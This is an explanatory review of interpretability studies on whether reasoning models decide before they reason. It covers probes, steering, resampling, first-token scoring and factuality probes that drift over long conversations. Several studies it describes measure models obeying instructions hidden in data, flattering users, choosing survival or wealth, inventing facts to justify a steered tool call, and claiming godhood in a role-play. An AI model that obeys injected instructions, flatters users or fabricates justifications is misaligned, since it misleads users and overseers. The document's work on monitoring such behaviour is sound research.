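### Tool calls before any reasoning

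Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so a model could decide early and still write hundreds of tokens of apparent deliberation. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for such decisions in tool calls, which are requests to run an outside function such as a weather lookup. They studied Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks.

In the first benchmark, When2Call, the right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or admit that no available tool can help. The second combines two parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), one where a tool can satisfy the request and one where no available tool is relevant.

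The researchers let each model reason and respond, and recorded whether it called a tool. They then ran a forward pass over the prompt and response and saved activations at nine positions, from just before the first reasoning token to the first token after the reasoning. They trained a separate logistic regression for each position and each sampled layer.

Before the first reasoning token, the best probe's AUROC, which is not the same as accuracy, was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark and above 0.95 in three.

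The scores fell markedly about 5 per cent of the way into the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The model may have become less certain at first, or an activation early in the reasoning may mostly represent the sentence in progress, while the model can still retrieve the earlier information from the cache.

A more serious problem is that the researchers do not report how well the outcome can be predicted from the text alone. Some prompts in When2Call offer no tools at all. The two parts of the BFCL test differ mainly in whether a tool fits the request, which a good reader could judge from the prompt. The probe may therefore detect whether a suitable tool is available, and the model may usually act on that fact. If so, the probe could predict the outcome even if the activations did not encode a decision.

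To test for causation, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the models with α times v, where v is the average pre-generation activation for cases with a tool call minus the average for cases without one. A positive α should encourage tool calls and a negative one should suppress them. Each test used 100 new examples in which the model had originally done the opposite of what the steering should encourage. The table shows how many decisions changed at the weakest and strongest settings. The size of α ranged from 4 to 12, except for GLM on BFCL, where it ranged from 10 to 30 because the activations were larger.

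| Model and benchmark | Tool calls suppressed | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 10% to 49% | 16% to 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 6% to 26% | 11% to 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 10% to 11% | 3% to 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 9% to 58% | 29% to 79% |

Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task, with a similar activation size, changed no decisions, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the results. But even the strongest steering left many decisions unchanged, most of all in GLM on When2Call. If the researchers did not rescale v, an α of 12 moves an activation by twelve times the distance between the two averages, which may produce activations unlike any that occur naturally.

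The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the model's state before it starts to write. The researchers computed v from pre-generation activations, but they added it both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote its response. Steering late in the reasoning could therefore have changed a decision. A cleaner test would steer only while the model reads the prompt.

The same confound makes Qwen's two modes hard to compare. At the strongest setting on When2Call, steering changed 49 and 62 per cent of decisions when the model reasoned first, but 18 and 29 per cent when it answered directly. Reasoning may have made the decisions easier to change, or the longer responses may have received more steering.

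### An early decision or an early leaning?

The tool-call results could mean that the model decides before it reasons and then writes a justification. They could also mean that it starts with a leaning that it usually follows, though its reasoning can still reverse it.

A high AUROC could mean that the model has already decided, or only that it leans one way. Suppose a model calls a tool in 95 per cent of rollouts on half of the prompts and in 5 per cent on the other half. A probe that identifies the two groups perfectly has an AUROC of 0.95, even though one rollout in twenty goes against the model's leaning on that prompt. In Esakkiraja and colleagues' study, the early probes agreed with the probes at the end of the reasoning in over 80 per cent of cases. The reasoning may have changed the outcome in some of the remaining cases, and the early probe may have been wrong in others.

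The best evidence for later justification comes from what the models wrote under steering. Two other language models compared each steered response with the original and chose one of six descriptions. When steering made Qwen call a tool on When2Call, both chose the same description in 58 cases. In 53 of these, the response contained invented facts, default values or user intentions that supported the call. For example, one user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool available set the volume. Qwen originally replied that it couldn't play music. Under steering, it wrote reasoning that ended in setting the volume to 100.

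This shows that a model can write a bad argument for an action that researchers have pushed it towards, but not that its ordinary reasoning works the same way. Since the steering continued throughout the reasoning, the invented argument may also have helped cause the call. In an older study, which Maar and colleagues cite, Turpin and colleagues (2023) used the prompt instead of steering to bias models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that supported it.

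Other results fit a leaning better than a settled decision. When steering suppressed GLM's tool calls on BFCL, 24 of the 39 changed decisions on which the judges agreed came from responses that visibly wavered between actions. In all eight combinations of model, benchmark and steering direction, the examples that changed had longer reasoning before steering than those that didn't. For Qwen on When2Call, examples that switched to a tool call had averaged 420 reasoning tokens, compared with 158 for those that didn't switch. Longer reasoning may be a sign of a closer decision, and a weak leaning should be easier to reverse than a strong one.

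### Resampling to find where outcomes diverge

Letting the model continue many times from the same point is a more direct way to tell a decision from a leaning. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) did this with four open reasoning models and six kinds of behaviour. Three of the tests were multiple-choice questions about short-sighted rewards, survival and wealth. The others measured compliance with requests that a model might refuse, obedience to instructions hidden in data, and flattery of users who were in the wrong.

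The researchers drew ten responses to each prompt at temperature 1. Depending on the model and test, between 23 and 88 per cent of prompts produced the behaviour in some responses but not others, so the outcome was not settled when the model finished reading them. The true shares are probably higher, because ten responses can miss the less likely outcome. A behaviour with a 90 per cent chance of occurring in each response will occur in all ten about 35 per cent of the time.

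For prompts on which all ten responses agreed, Kortukov and colleagues conclude that the model had effectively decided before reasoning. The agreement alone doesn't show this. A model that multiplies two large numbers step by step may reach the same answer every time and still need every step. To find out whether the reasoning matters on such prompts, researchers would have to alter or remove it.

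To find where the outcome became settled on the other prompts, the researchers cut each response after every sentence and drew ten new continuations from each cut. A response of 40 sentences thus requires 400 continuations. The share that show the behaviour estimates how likely it still is at that point. Write p(c) for this chance after context c, and P(s | c) for the probability that the next sentence is s. The chances before and after a sentence satisfy

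p(c) = Σ P(s | c) × p(c, s), summed over all possible sentences s

Suppose a model has a 60 per cent chance of complying. It might be equally likely to continue with a sentence that raises this to 90 per cent or one that lowers it to 30. The sentence it samples then strongly affects whether it complies, although the average chance is still 60 per cent. If the model had already decided, the chance would stay near 0 or 100 per cent whatever it wrote next.

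Sentences that considered one of the possible actions often changed the chances substantially. In one example from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, responses that began "Okay, so I need to" ended in compliance 70 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for "Alright, so I need to". Each opening had only ten continuations, so a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. The example illustrates the method but is weak evidence that the opening matters.

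Earlier work applied the same idea to single tokens. According to Kortukov and colleagues, *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) found that several answers remain possible while a model reasons about a factual question, and that each new token can change how likely each answer is.

### Forecasts from unfinished reasoning

Resampling is too slow to use while a model is answering a user, so researchers have tried to read the remaining uncertainty from activations. Esakkiraja and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which found enough information about correctness in unfinished reasoning for a program to stop it early. They also cite *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana and colleagues, 2026), which used probes to distinguish when a model is still forming a belief from when it has formed one and keeps reasoning.

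Kortukov and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the chance of each behaviour, which they had measured by resampling. Each probe took the activation at the end of a sentence as input. They used 100 prompts for training and 100 others for testing. The probes correctly identified whether a behaviour was more likely than not in 64 to 91 per cent of cases. Accuracy exceeded 70 per cent in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behaviour, and was highest for refusal. The average error in the predicted chance was typically 0.1 to 0.2 on the three open-ended tests and 0.2 to 0.3 on the multiple-choice tests.

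These errors were clearly smaller than those from random guesses or from always predicting the average. But the researchers didn't compare the probes with a program that reads only the prompt and the reasoning so far. If the model has just written that a request is dangerous, a reader can probably predict a refusal without seeing the model's activations. Part of the measured error also comes from estimating each chance from only ten continuations.

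The researchers then trained a second set of probes only on activations from the final answers, where the behaviour was already present. These probes predicted later behaviour from early reasoning much less well than the first set did, and the gap shrank towards the end. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models represent upcoming behaviour differently from behaviour already in the text. Part of the gap could also come from the change of position, since the second set was not trained on activations from the reasoning. Either way, a probe trained on finished refusals may predict poorly whether a model is about to refuse.

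The researchers also used the forecasts to steer the model without altering its activations. At each step, the model wrote several possible next sentences, and a small neural network trained on the same task chose the one that made the behaviour most or least likely. The table shows the effect on compliance in the refusal test.

| Model | Sentences chosen against compliance | No steering | Sentences chosen for compliance |
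|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 29.0% | 70.2% | 89.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 35.7% | 48.3% | 72.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.3% | 15.7% | 43.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 32.3% | 52.0% | 65.7% |

The model might have written any of the sentences by itself, so unnatural activations can't explain a changed outcome. The usual kind of steering broke nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's responses on this test. The results are strong evidence that many outcomes were still undecided after the model had read the prompt, and that the text it wrote next helped determine them.

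These results don't show how much of the effect came from the reasoning, because the method also selected sentences in the final answer. If a model was equally likely to begin its answer by refusing or by helping, selecting one of those openings could decide the outcome. Applying the selection only to the reasoning, then letting the model write its answer without selection, would separate the two effects.

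## What is missed when the model is not allowed to respond?

Many studies replace the response with something quicker to measure. Some compare the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token, and others run a detector on the activations at the end of the prompt. The token probabilities can favour a different answer from the one the model would write, especially when it would refuse or begin with a remark. A detector that reads only the prompt's activations gives every response to that prompt the same score. Neither method can show behaviour that develops over many tokens.

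### Choosing by the first token

To score a multiple-choice question without a response, researchers label the options with letters, run one forward pass and look up the probability of each letter as the next token. The most probable letter counts as the model's answer. With two options, they can also calculate a graded score:

score for A = P("A") / (P("A") + P("B"))

This formula ignores every token except "Yes" and "No". In the bridge example, "Yes" had a probability of 0.45. If "No" has 0.01, the score for "Yes" is 0.45/0.46, or 98 per cent. But more than half of the rollouts begin with some other word, such as the "I" of "I can't say". If the model vouches for the bridge only when it starts with "Yes", it does so in 45 per cent of rollouts.

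The method suited older models better. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that classifiers such as BERT could give probabilities only to the available options, and that early base models such as GPT-3 followed instructions too poorly for their written answers to be interpretable. The method also works well when the answer is a single token and comes first. At a temperature of 1, the token's probability is then the expected share of rollouts that give this answer, without the sampling error of counting them. However, *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) warns that the first token may belong to a preliminary comment. It adds that ChatGPT provides probabilities for at most five tokens, so an option outside the top five gets no score.

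Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the two methods disagree in six early chat models. They recorded each model's most probable letter, then had the model write an answer with greedy decoding and used a classifier to identify the option it chose. The results on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, were as follows.

| Model | Questions where the two answers differ | Accuracy of written answers | Accuracy of first-token answers |
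|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2, 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B, v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B, v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Mixtral's accuracy differs by only 0.4 points between the two methods, although they gave different answers to one question in eleven. Some of these disagreements lowered its accuracy and others raised it, so they largely cancelled out. A first-token score can therefore be a fair estimate of a model's average accuracy but a poor guide to its answer on a particular question.

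The researchers also used 414 survey questions about public issues, on which the mismatch fell from 66.2 per cent for the smallest Llama 2 model to 13.3 per cent for the largest. Refusals explained part of the mismatch, but a considerable share remained when refusals were excluded. On MMLU, the smallest Llama 2 model refused every question in the subject "moral scenarios", but first-token scoring still assigned a letter to each one.

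Stricter instructions to answer with a letter reduced the mismatch for five of the six models but didn't remove it. Showing the model an example of the format often increased the mismatch. When the example ended in "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model gave "C" the highest probability of any letter about 85 per cent of the time, even though the researchers shuffled the options. Its written answers were spread more evenly across the letters.

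In five of the six models, written answers also changed less when the options were reordered. Some of that stability may come from refusals, since a model that refuses a question in every order counts as perfectly consistent.

The mismatch was smaller in the larger Llama 2 models, so larger models may have less of this problem. But models that reason before they answer have a different problem, because their first token belongs to the reasoning. Researchers can read the letter probabilities after the reasoning, but they have to generate the reasoning first. Kortukov and colleagues' resampling also showed that a different chain of reasoning can end in a different choice.

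### Measuring steering on letters and on text

The same shortcut can mislead in steering experiments, where researchers often want to know how much a direction changes behaviour. Suppose steering raises the log-odds of "B" over "A" by 2. If B started at 2 per cent, it rises to 13 per cent, and with greedy decoding the model still chooses A. If B started at 30 per cent, it rises to 76 per cent, and the model switches to B. So an average shift in probability over many questions doesn't show how many answers changed.

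Scores based on letters can also look normal when the model no longer works. Suppose strong steering makes the model repeat one word, which gets a probability of 0.995, while "B" gets 0.004 and "A" gets 0.001. The score for B, which compares only the two letters, is then 80 per cent, although the model would almost never write either. Ordinary steering did break nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's responses in Kortukov and colleagues' refusal test.

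In open-ended text, steering usually acts on every token, and each new token also depends on the steered text before it. A small push at each token can therefore add up to a large change in the response. The effect can also weaken if the model corrects an odd passage it has written. So the effect on a letter's probability is neither an upper nor a lower limit for the effect on a full response. To compare the two, researchers would need to apply the same direction at the same strength to the same questions, and report how many of the written responses were unusable.

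### Supplied openings and chosen openings

Researchers sometimes avoid the first-token problem by writing the start of the response themselves, for example "The answer is", and reading the next-token probabilities. This measures what the model does after that opening, but not how often it would have chosen the opening. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck et al., 2026) measured the two separately.

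Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model, was trained to answer as one of two characters, Alice or Bob. Each multiple-choice question began with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", and the questions were the same under both labels. Alice answered A questions correctly and refused B questions, while Bob did the opposite. Every response started with "I am Alice" or "I am Bob", so the opening showed which character the model had picked.

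For one measurement, the researchers supplied the name and checked the answer. For the other, they supplied nothing and measured how likely the model was to pick each name. If the model always picks one of the two, its accuracy on A questions is

accuracy = P(Alice) × accuracy as Alice + P(Bob) × accuracy as Bob

After the first stage of training, the model picked each name about half the time. When the name was supplied, Alice and Bob each answered their own kind of question correctly and refused the other kind. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to A questions only. After that, the model picked Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on A questions and fell from 0.40 to zero on B questions.

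A test that supplied "I am Bob" before every B question would have measured how well the model answers as Bob, but it would have missed that accuracy fell because the model no longer picked Bob. The fall in accuracy doesn't show that the model had lost the ability to answer.

The study also shows how easy it is to confuse the two kinds of measurement. The chance of picking Alice about doubled, so accuracy on A questions should have doubled too, but it rose by only about half. Barzdukas and colleagues later traced this to the sampling settings. They had read the name probabilities from the model's predictions but measured accuracy on rollouts at temperature 0, which always use the more probable name. In preliminary runs at temperature 1, accuracy did double, from 0.30 to 0.60.

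### Detecting what the prompt already fixes

The other substitute for a response is the model's state before it starts to write. How much a detector misses by using only this state depends on what it has to detect. Some properties belong to the prompt rather than to any one response.

One of these is *semantic entropy*, which measures how much a model's answers to a question differ in meaning. Researchers sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate the entropy H from each group's share of the answers. If ten answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" all mean Canberra, H is 0. If seven mean Canberra, two Sydney and one Melbourne, H is 0.80. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

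Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained linear probes to predict whether this entropy was high or low. They recorded one activation at the last prompt token and another at the end of a written answer, just before the end marker. In later layers, the AUROC was between 0.7 and 0.95 after the answer, depending on the model and dataset, and only slightly lower before it. One would expect a small difference, because the entropy describes all the answers the model might give, and the one it wrote adds little information.

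Some of the highest scores can be explained by the type of question. The BioASQ dataset contains many yes-or-no questions, whose answers have few possible meanings, so a probe can do well by recognising such questions. In another test, adding a passage containing the answer to each trivia question raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 26 to 78 per cent and lowered its average entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although its training included no such passages.

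Generating a response can make information from the prompt easier to read from the model's activations. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions, without the images, and asked it to imagine each scene. For every pair of captions, they compared how similar the model's activations were with how similar a vision model's representations of the two images were. Their measure, centred kernel alignment, is 1 when the two sets of similarities agree perfectly and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

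Averaging activations over the prompt's tokens gave an alignment of 0.184, while averaging over 128 generated tokens gave 0.410. The choice of response can't explain much of this gain, because the image is the same whatever the model writes, and different random seeds gave nearly the same result. Writing about the scene seems to have brought out knowledge that was hard to read from the activations on the caption alone. Part of the gap may come from the choice of layer, since the main experiments used the top layer and prompt activations aligned best at intermediate layers.

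Averaging activations over the response worked better than using any single response token, but averaging over the prompt worked no better than using its last few tokens. Adding "Let me recall what I know" to the start of a direct answer sharply raised the alignment before the model had written anything about the scene.

Despite the paper's title, this result concerns what a scene looks like. The researchers point out that alignment doesn't measure whether a particular response is correct.

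### Detecting what one response contains

A model can answer the same prompt correctly in some rollouts and wrongly in others. In the Australian example, three rollouts in ten are wrong, so a detector that reads only the activations on the prompt can at best report a 30 per cent risk for all of them. Once the model has written "Sydney", a detector that also reads the activations on the response can tell that rollout from the others. The same is true of a model that lies in only some of its rollouts.

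The gain from reading part of a response can be calculated. Write p for the chance of an error given the prompt, and pₛ for the chance after the model has written a passage s. The smallest possible average squared error of a forecast is

before the response: p(1 − p)

after the passage: Σ P(s) pₛ(1 − pₛ)

The smallest expected squared error in predicting a mistake is never larger after seeing the response's opening sentence than before. Suppose the opening sentence raises the chance of a mistake to 0.9 in a quarter of the rollouts and lowers it to 0.1 in the rest. The average chance is still 0.3, but the smallest expected squared error falls from 0.21 to 0.09.

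In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared the two positions directly. They trained a small neural network to predict from one layer's activations whether an answer would be correct, first using only the question's tokens and then adding the answer's. They tested three models on four sets of questions, with GPT-4o judging the answers. The table shows the AUROCs.

| Model and input | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | MMLU-Pro | WebQuestions |
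|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, question | 0.821 | 0.799 | 0.712 | 0.808 |
| Llama 2 7B, question and answer | 0.890 | 0.838 | 0.779 | 0.828 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, question | 0.873 | 0.833 | 0.822 | 0.840 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, question and answer | 0.940 | 0.884 | 0.871 | 0.877 |
| Gemma 3 4B, question | 0.839 | 0.830 | 0.747 | 0.796 |
| Gemma 3 4B, question and answer | 0.888 | 0.860 | 0.759 | 0.831 |

Adding the answer helped in all twelve cases, by 0.044 on average. The gain was still 0.05 to 0.07 on TriviaQA, where answers are often a single token, so even a short response can help a detector. The question alone still gave a useful forecast, probably because many questions are either easy or hard for a model in almost every rollout.

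The researchers also tested the detector partway through responses on MMLU-Pro, where the model writes out several steps. The AUROC rose steadily as the detector was given more of the answer, and was 0.049 higher with the whole answer than with the first 5 per cent. The table shows about the same gap between the question alone and the full answer, so the first 5 per cent probably added little. Part of the rise may be because the researchers trained this detector only on complete answers.

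The difference is much larger in a study where the outcome is hard to predict from the prompt. When Rathmayr and colleagues trained their probes for unsupported claims at the last prompt token, the AUROC was 0.522 to 0.524, close to chance. Near the end of the response it was 0.632 to 0.703, and averaging over the whole response added at least 0.1 more. The models were reading responses they hadn't written, so their activations at the end of the prompt couldn't reflect a plan for those responses. The probes might have done better at that point if the models had written their own.

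Here too, a single activation was a poor summary of the whole text, perhaps because an unsupported claim may take up only a few words in the middle.

### Two answers to the same question

A detector that reads the response may still be relying on the question. If it has learned that the model usually gets long logic puzzles wrong, it can score well without using anything in the response. Comparing its scores for a right and a wrong answer to the same question removes this advantage, because a probe that reads only the prompt gives both answers the same score.

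Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, ran this comparison on a model with 2.6 billion parameters that passes each token through its layers four times. The model worked on logic puzzles with known answers. Kirin applied a linear probe to the activations over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, keeping only responses that had not stated an answer by then. The probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens.

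On a second set of 1,164 questions, a forecast from those token probabilities and simple features of the question did about as well as the probe, so much of the probe's signal may have reflected how difficult the questions were. But between two answers to the same question, the probe gave the correct one a higher score 74 per cent of the time (73 pairs, standard error about 5 percentage points). A language model that Kirin trained to read the same tokens as text also did about as well as the probe, so much of the probe's signal was already present in the text.

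The test has positive results for only one model and one kind of puzzle. The model answered grade-school mathematics questions correctly so often that the comparison on them was inconclusive.

Kirin also corrects an error in its earlier versions that could easily occur in other work. Those versions stopped reading at the line "FINAL ANSWER" and described the forecast as made before the answer. A later check of 1,557 responses found that 56 per cent had stated the correct conclusion by that point, so the probe might only have been checking an answer already in the text.

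### Self-correction under steering

Some behaviour is a reaction to what the model has just written, so nothing corresponds to it at the end of the prompt. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found an example while steering models away from the question.

They asked five models to explain everyday and technical topics, such as how to calculate a probability. While each model wrote, they strengthened a feature for an unrelated subject at every token. They got the features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations into many separate features. For each feature, they chose a strength at which the first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Another language model split each response into attempts, wherever the responding model explicitly started again, and scored them.

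In one case, the researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B towards body positions. It began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75, although the second included a stray reference to a law of optics.

Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4 per cent of about 4,900 steered responses, and the new attempt was better in 3.8 per cent. The four smaller models improved this way less than 1 per cent of the time. None of the 7,892 responses without steering contained a restart. Measuring only the first token or first sentence would have shown only that the steering worked.

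The model doesn't need to detect the steering to restart, because reading its own off-topic text is enough. The researchers copied the first 500 to 2,000 characters of these responses into a new conversation and let the model continue without steering. It restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent in the matching test with steering. Steering also made it harder for the model to recover, with about half of the steered corrections succeeding, compared with about 95 per cent of the unsteered ones.

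It is less clear what happens after the restart, because the steering continues and the model could drift off again. McKenzie and colleagues compared the text after the restart in 447 successful corrections with two kinds of steered continuation. The text after a natural restart scored 54.5 for relevance, compared with 30.4 for a continuation that followed an ordinary on-topic passage of the same length and 8.7 for one with no earlier text. They conclude that recent on-topic text explains only about half of the recovery. However, they selected the 447 cases because the correction succeeded and didn't select the other continuations in this way, which could account for some of the difference.

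Some features seem to contribute to the restarts. The researchers chose 26 features that distinguished on-topic from off-topic responses, and setting them to zero reduced the share of responses with a restart from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent. Removing random features of similar strength did not make successful corrections less common. Prompting Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic had a larger effect, raising restarts to 31.7 per cent and successful ones to 14.8 per cent.

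All these figures count only explicit restarts, so they miss cases where a model returns to the subject gradually, without comment. The researchers tried a broader scoring method that included these cases, but it rated gradual shifts much higher than human readers did, so they left it out of their results.

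## How do a model's representations change as a conversation accumulates?

During a long conversation, a factuality probe trained on short prompts can start to score false answers higher than true ones. In the best-documented case, this happened for questions about the conversation's topic, while the probe still worked on general questions. The model's answers to the topical questions also became much less accurate. It is less clear whether the model had changed its beliefs, the model was playing a role, or the probe had stopped measuring factuality.

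Some change is unavoidable because activations encode the text so far. For example, in the post *Meandering on Manifolds*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire had Llama 3.1 8B read short stories and saved the activation at the end of each sentence. As the mood of a story changed, the activations moved along a curved surface that represents emotions.

Lampinen and colleagues tested the same questions at successive points in a conversation. The model's representations of the answers changed, even though the correct answers and the model's weights stayed the same.

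### Scoring an answer after each turn

Most of the experiments use Gemma 3 27B, a chat model from Google. To build the question sets, the researchers had a language model write yes-or-no questions on a topic and rewrite each one to reverse the correct answer, then filtered the results by hand. "Yes" and "No" were correct equally often, so a probe that only distinguished the two words would do no better than chance. The paper describes the sets as relatively large but doesn't give their sizes.

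Generic questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" or "Are you a large language model?", should have the same answer in any context. Topical questions concern the subject of a particular conversation. The topical questions for a conversation about machine consciousness included "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences).

The researchers recorded the activation at the answer token for both answers to each question. They trained a logistic regression probe on 90 per cent of the generic questions to predict whether an answer was factual. They then applied the probe, without retraining it, after successive turns of a conversation (a turn is a user message plus the reply). They chose the layer using held-out generic questions, including some asked within the conversations under study. This favours layers where the generic scores stay stable, but the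 pattern was similar in all layers where the probe worked reliably.

Write φ(q, a) for the log-odds the probe gives that answer a to question q is factual, a⁺ for the factual answer and a⁻ for the other one. The *margin score* is

margin = Σ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)], summed over all questions i

Here is an invented example with two questions.

| Question | Factual answer, before | False answer, before | Factual answer, after | False answer, after |
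|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Before the conversation, the differences are 3 and 2, so the margin is 5. Afterwards they are −3 and 1, so the margin is −2, even though the probe still ranks the answers to question B correctly. A negative margin therefore means the probe is wrong on balance, though it can still be right about some questions.

Subtracting the two scores also removes any shift that affects both answers equally. This was useful in the conversation about consciousness, where every answer's score moved somewhat towards the non-factual side.

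### Opposite day

The researchers began with a short script in which the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The assistant agrees, then answers two questions falsely, claiming for instance that the Earth is larger than the sun.

After the first turn, the gap between factual and false answers to held-out science questions shrank considerably, and after the two examples it reversed. A direction for ethics, fitted the same way, also reversed. Qwen3 14B showed both effects, though less clearly. Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0 to 11.8 per cent. The direction may therefore have represented the answer the model was supposed to give, which in ordinary chats is usually the factual one.

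To separate the two, the researchers added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data and labelled each answer by whether it was factually correct. A direction that fits both the ordinary and the opposite-day examples has to score factual answers higher whether or not the model is answering falsely.

This rules out a probe that merely follows the model's answers on opposite day, but the probe could still follow them in other contexts. Directions fitted without these examples gave similar curves over the longer conversations.

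### Longer conversations

The first long script came from a published conversation with another model about its consciousness. The second was a role-play written by a language model, in which the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some Indian traditions) and ends up calling itself a god. The researchers used this second, more dramatic script because the answers to its questions are less disputable.

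In both conversations, the margin stayed roughly the same for generic questions but fell below zero for topical ones. The probe now scored false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones.

Gemma had written neither script, so the researchers also held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, changing the user's messages only where needed to fit its replies. The topical margin reversed in a similar way, so the effect doesn't depend on another writer's words.

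In another script, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing.

Stories that the assistant wrote at the user's request changed the margin far less than the conversations did. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed it, and one about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious changed it somewhat more. The stories and conversations differ in more than fictional framing, because each story arrives in one reply while the conversations build up their claims over several turns. Presenting identical claims both as a story and as the assistant's own statements would isolate the effect of the framing.

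Gemma 3 12B showed a similar but weaker shift, and the 4B version showed little reliable change. The smaller model may be less likely to adopt a role, or it may be worse at processing long contexts.

Finally, the researchers added a turn to the chakra conversation in which the user reveals that the assistant is under evaluation and asks it to report problems with its replies. The assistant then criticises its earlier replies. This exchange moved the topical margin considerably back towards the correct answers, but not above zero.

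### Comparing the margins with the model's answers

The researchers also report how accurately Gemma answered the questions in each context.

| Questions | Empty context | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
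| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

The large changes in accuracy match the changes in the margins. The model answered most of the topical questions wrongly where the topical margin became negative, but its accuracy on general facts fell by only 4 points where the generic margin held. A tester could therefore have found the main shift by asking the questions, without looking at any activations.

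Questions about the model's identity are a partial exception. The researchers count them as generic, but accuracy on them fell by more than a quarter in the chakra conversation, where the assistant claimed to be a god. A conversation can therefore affect questions that seem unrelated to its topic.

The three figures for consciousness match 19, 10 and 8 correct answers out of 22. If the set had only 22 questions, the standard error on 36.4 per cent would be about 10 points. The fall from 86.4 per cent would still be large, but the final figure would not be clearly below chance. The result also depends on treating the denial of consciousness as factual, which some philosophers would dispute.

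After the self-critical turn, the margin for generic questions fell, which the researchers had not expected. Accuracy on those questions stayed about the same, at 94.8 per cent. A monitor that treated a falling margin as a sign of unreliable answers would have raised a false alarm.

The margin and accuracy can differ because the margin measures how far apart the answers' scores are, while accuracy depends only on which answer ranks first. The gap between two answers could halve from 6 to 3 without changing their order. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that criticising the model's earlier replies might make it less confident in later ones. If so, the probability of a correct answer might fall from, say, 99 to 80 per cent, which would affect rollouts but not an accuracy score based on the most probable answer. Comparing these probabilities before and after the criticism would test the idea.

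### What steering adds

The main experiments can't show that the factuality direction causes the model's answers, because the researchers recorded the activations after supplying the answer. They acknowledge this and add that they haven't found the mechanism behind the shifts. They also can't rule out that asking a question changes the role the model is playing.

To test causation, they fitted a different direction at the token just before the answer, which predicted whether the correct answer to a generic question was "Yes" or "No". In an empty context, steering along this direction made the model more likely to answer "Yes" to both the consciousness and the chakra questions. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made it more likely to answer "No" to the chakra questions. After the consciousness conversation, steering still made it more likely to answer "Yes" to the consciousness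 questions.

A fixed direction can have opposite effects because the layers above it respond differently in different contexts. For a small amount α of steering along a direction v,

change in the log-odds of "Yes" ≈ α (v · g)

Here g is the gradient, which gives the effect on the log-odds of a small change in each number of the activation. The gradient depends on the rest of the activation and on the cached conversation. If v is (1, 0) and g is (2, 1) in an empty context, steering raises the log-odds by 2α. If g becomes (−1, 3) after a conversation, the same steering lowers them by α.

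These experiments show that researchers need to test steering in the contexts where they intend to use it. The experiments don't establish what caused the reversed margins, because they used a different direction at a different position.

### A role, a belief or a failing probe?

Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play explanation, which Shanahan and colleagues proposed for dialogue models in 2023. On this view, the representations change to fit the position the assistant is currently taking, while the model's knowledge stays the same. Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis is a more general attempt to capture such changes. It measures how close a model is to its default assistant persona.

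The argument script best supports this view, because a belief based on accumulated evidence should not switch sides whenever the speaker changes. The small effect of stories also fits, because in a story the assistant describes events without endorsing them.

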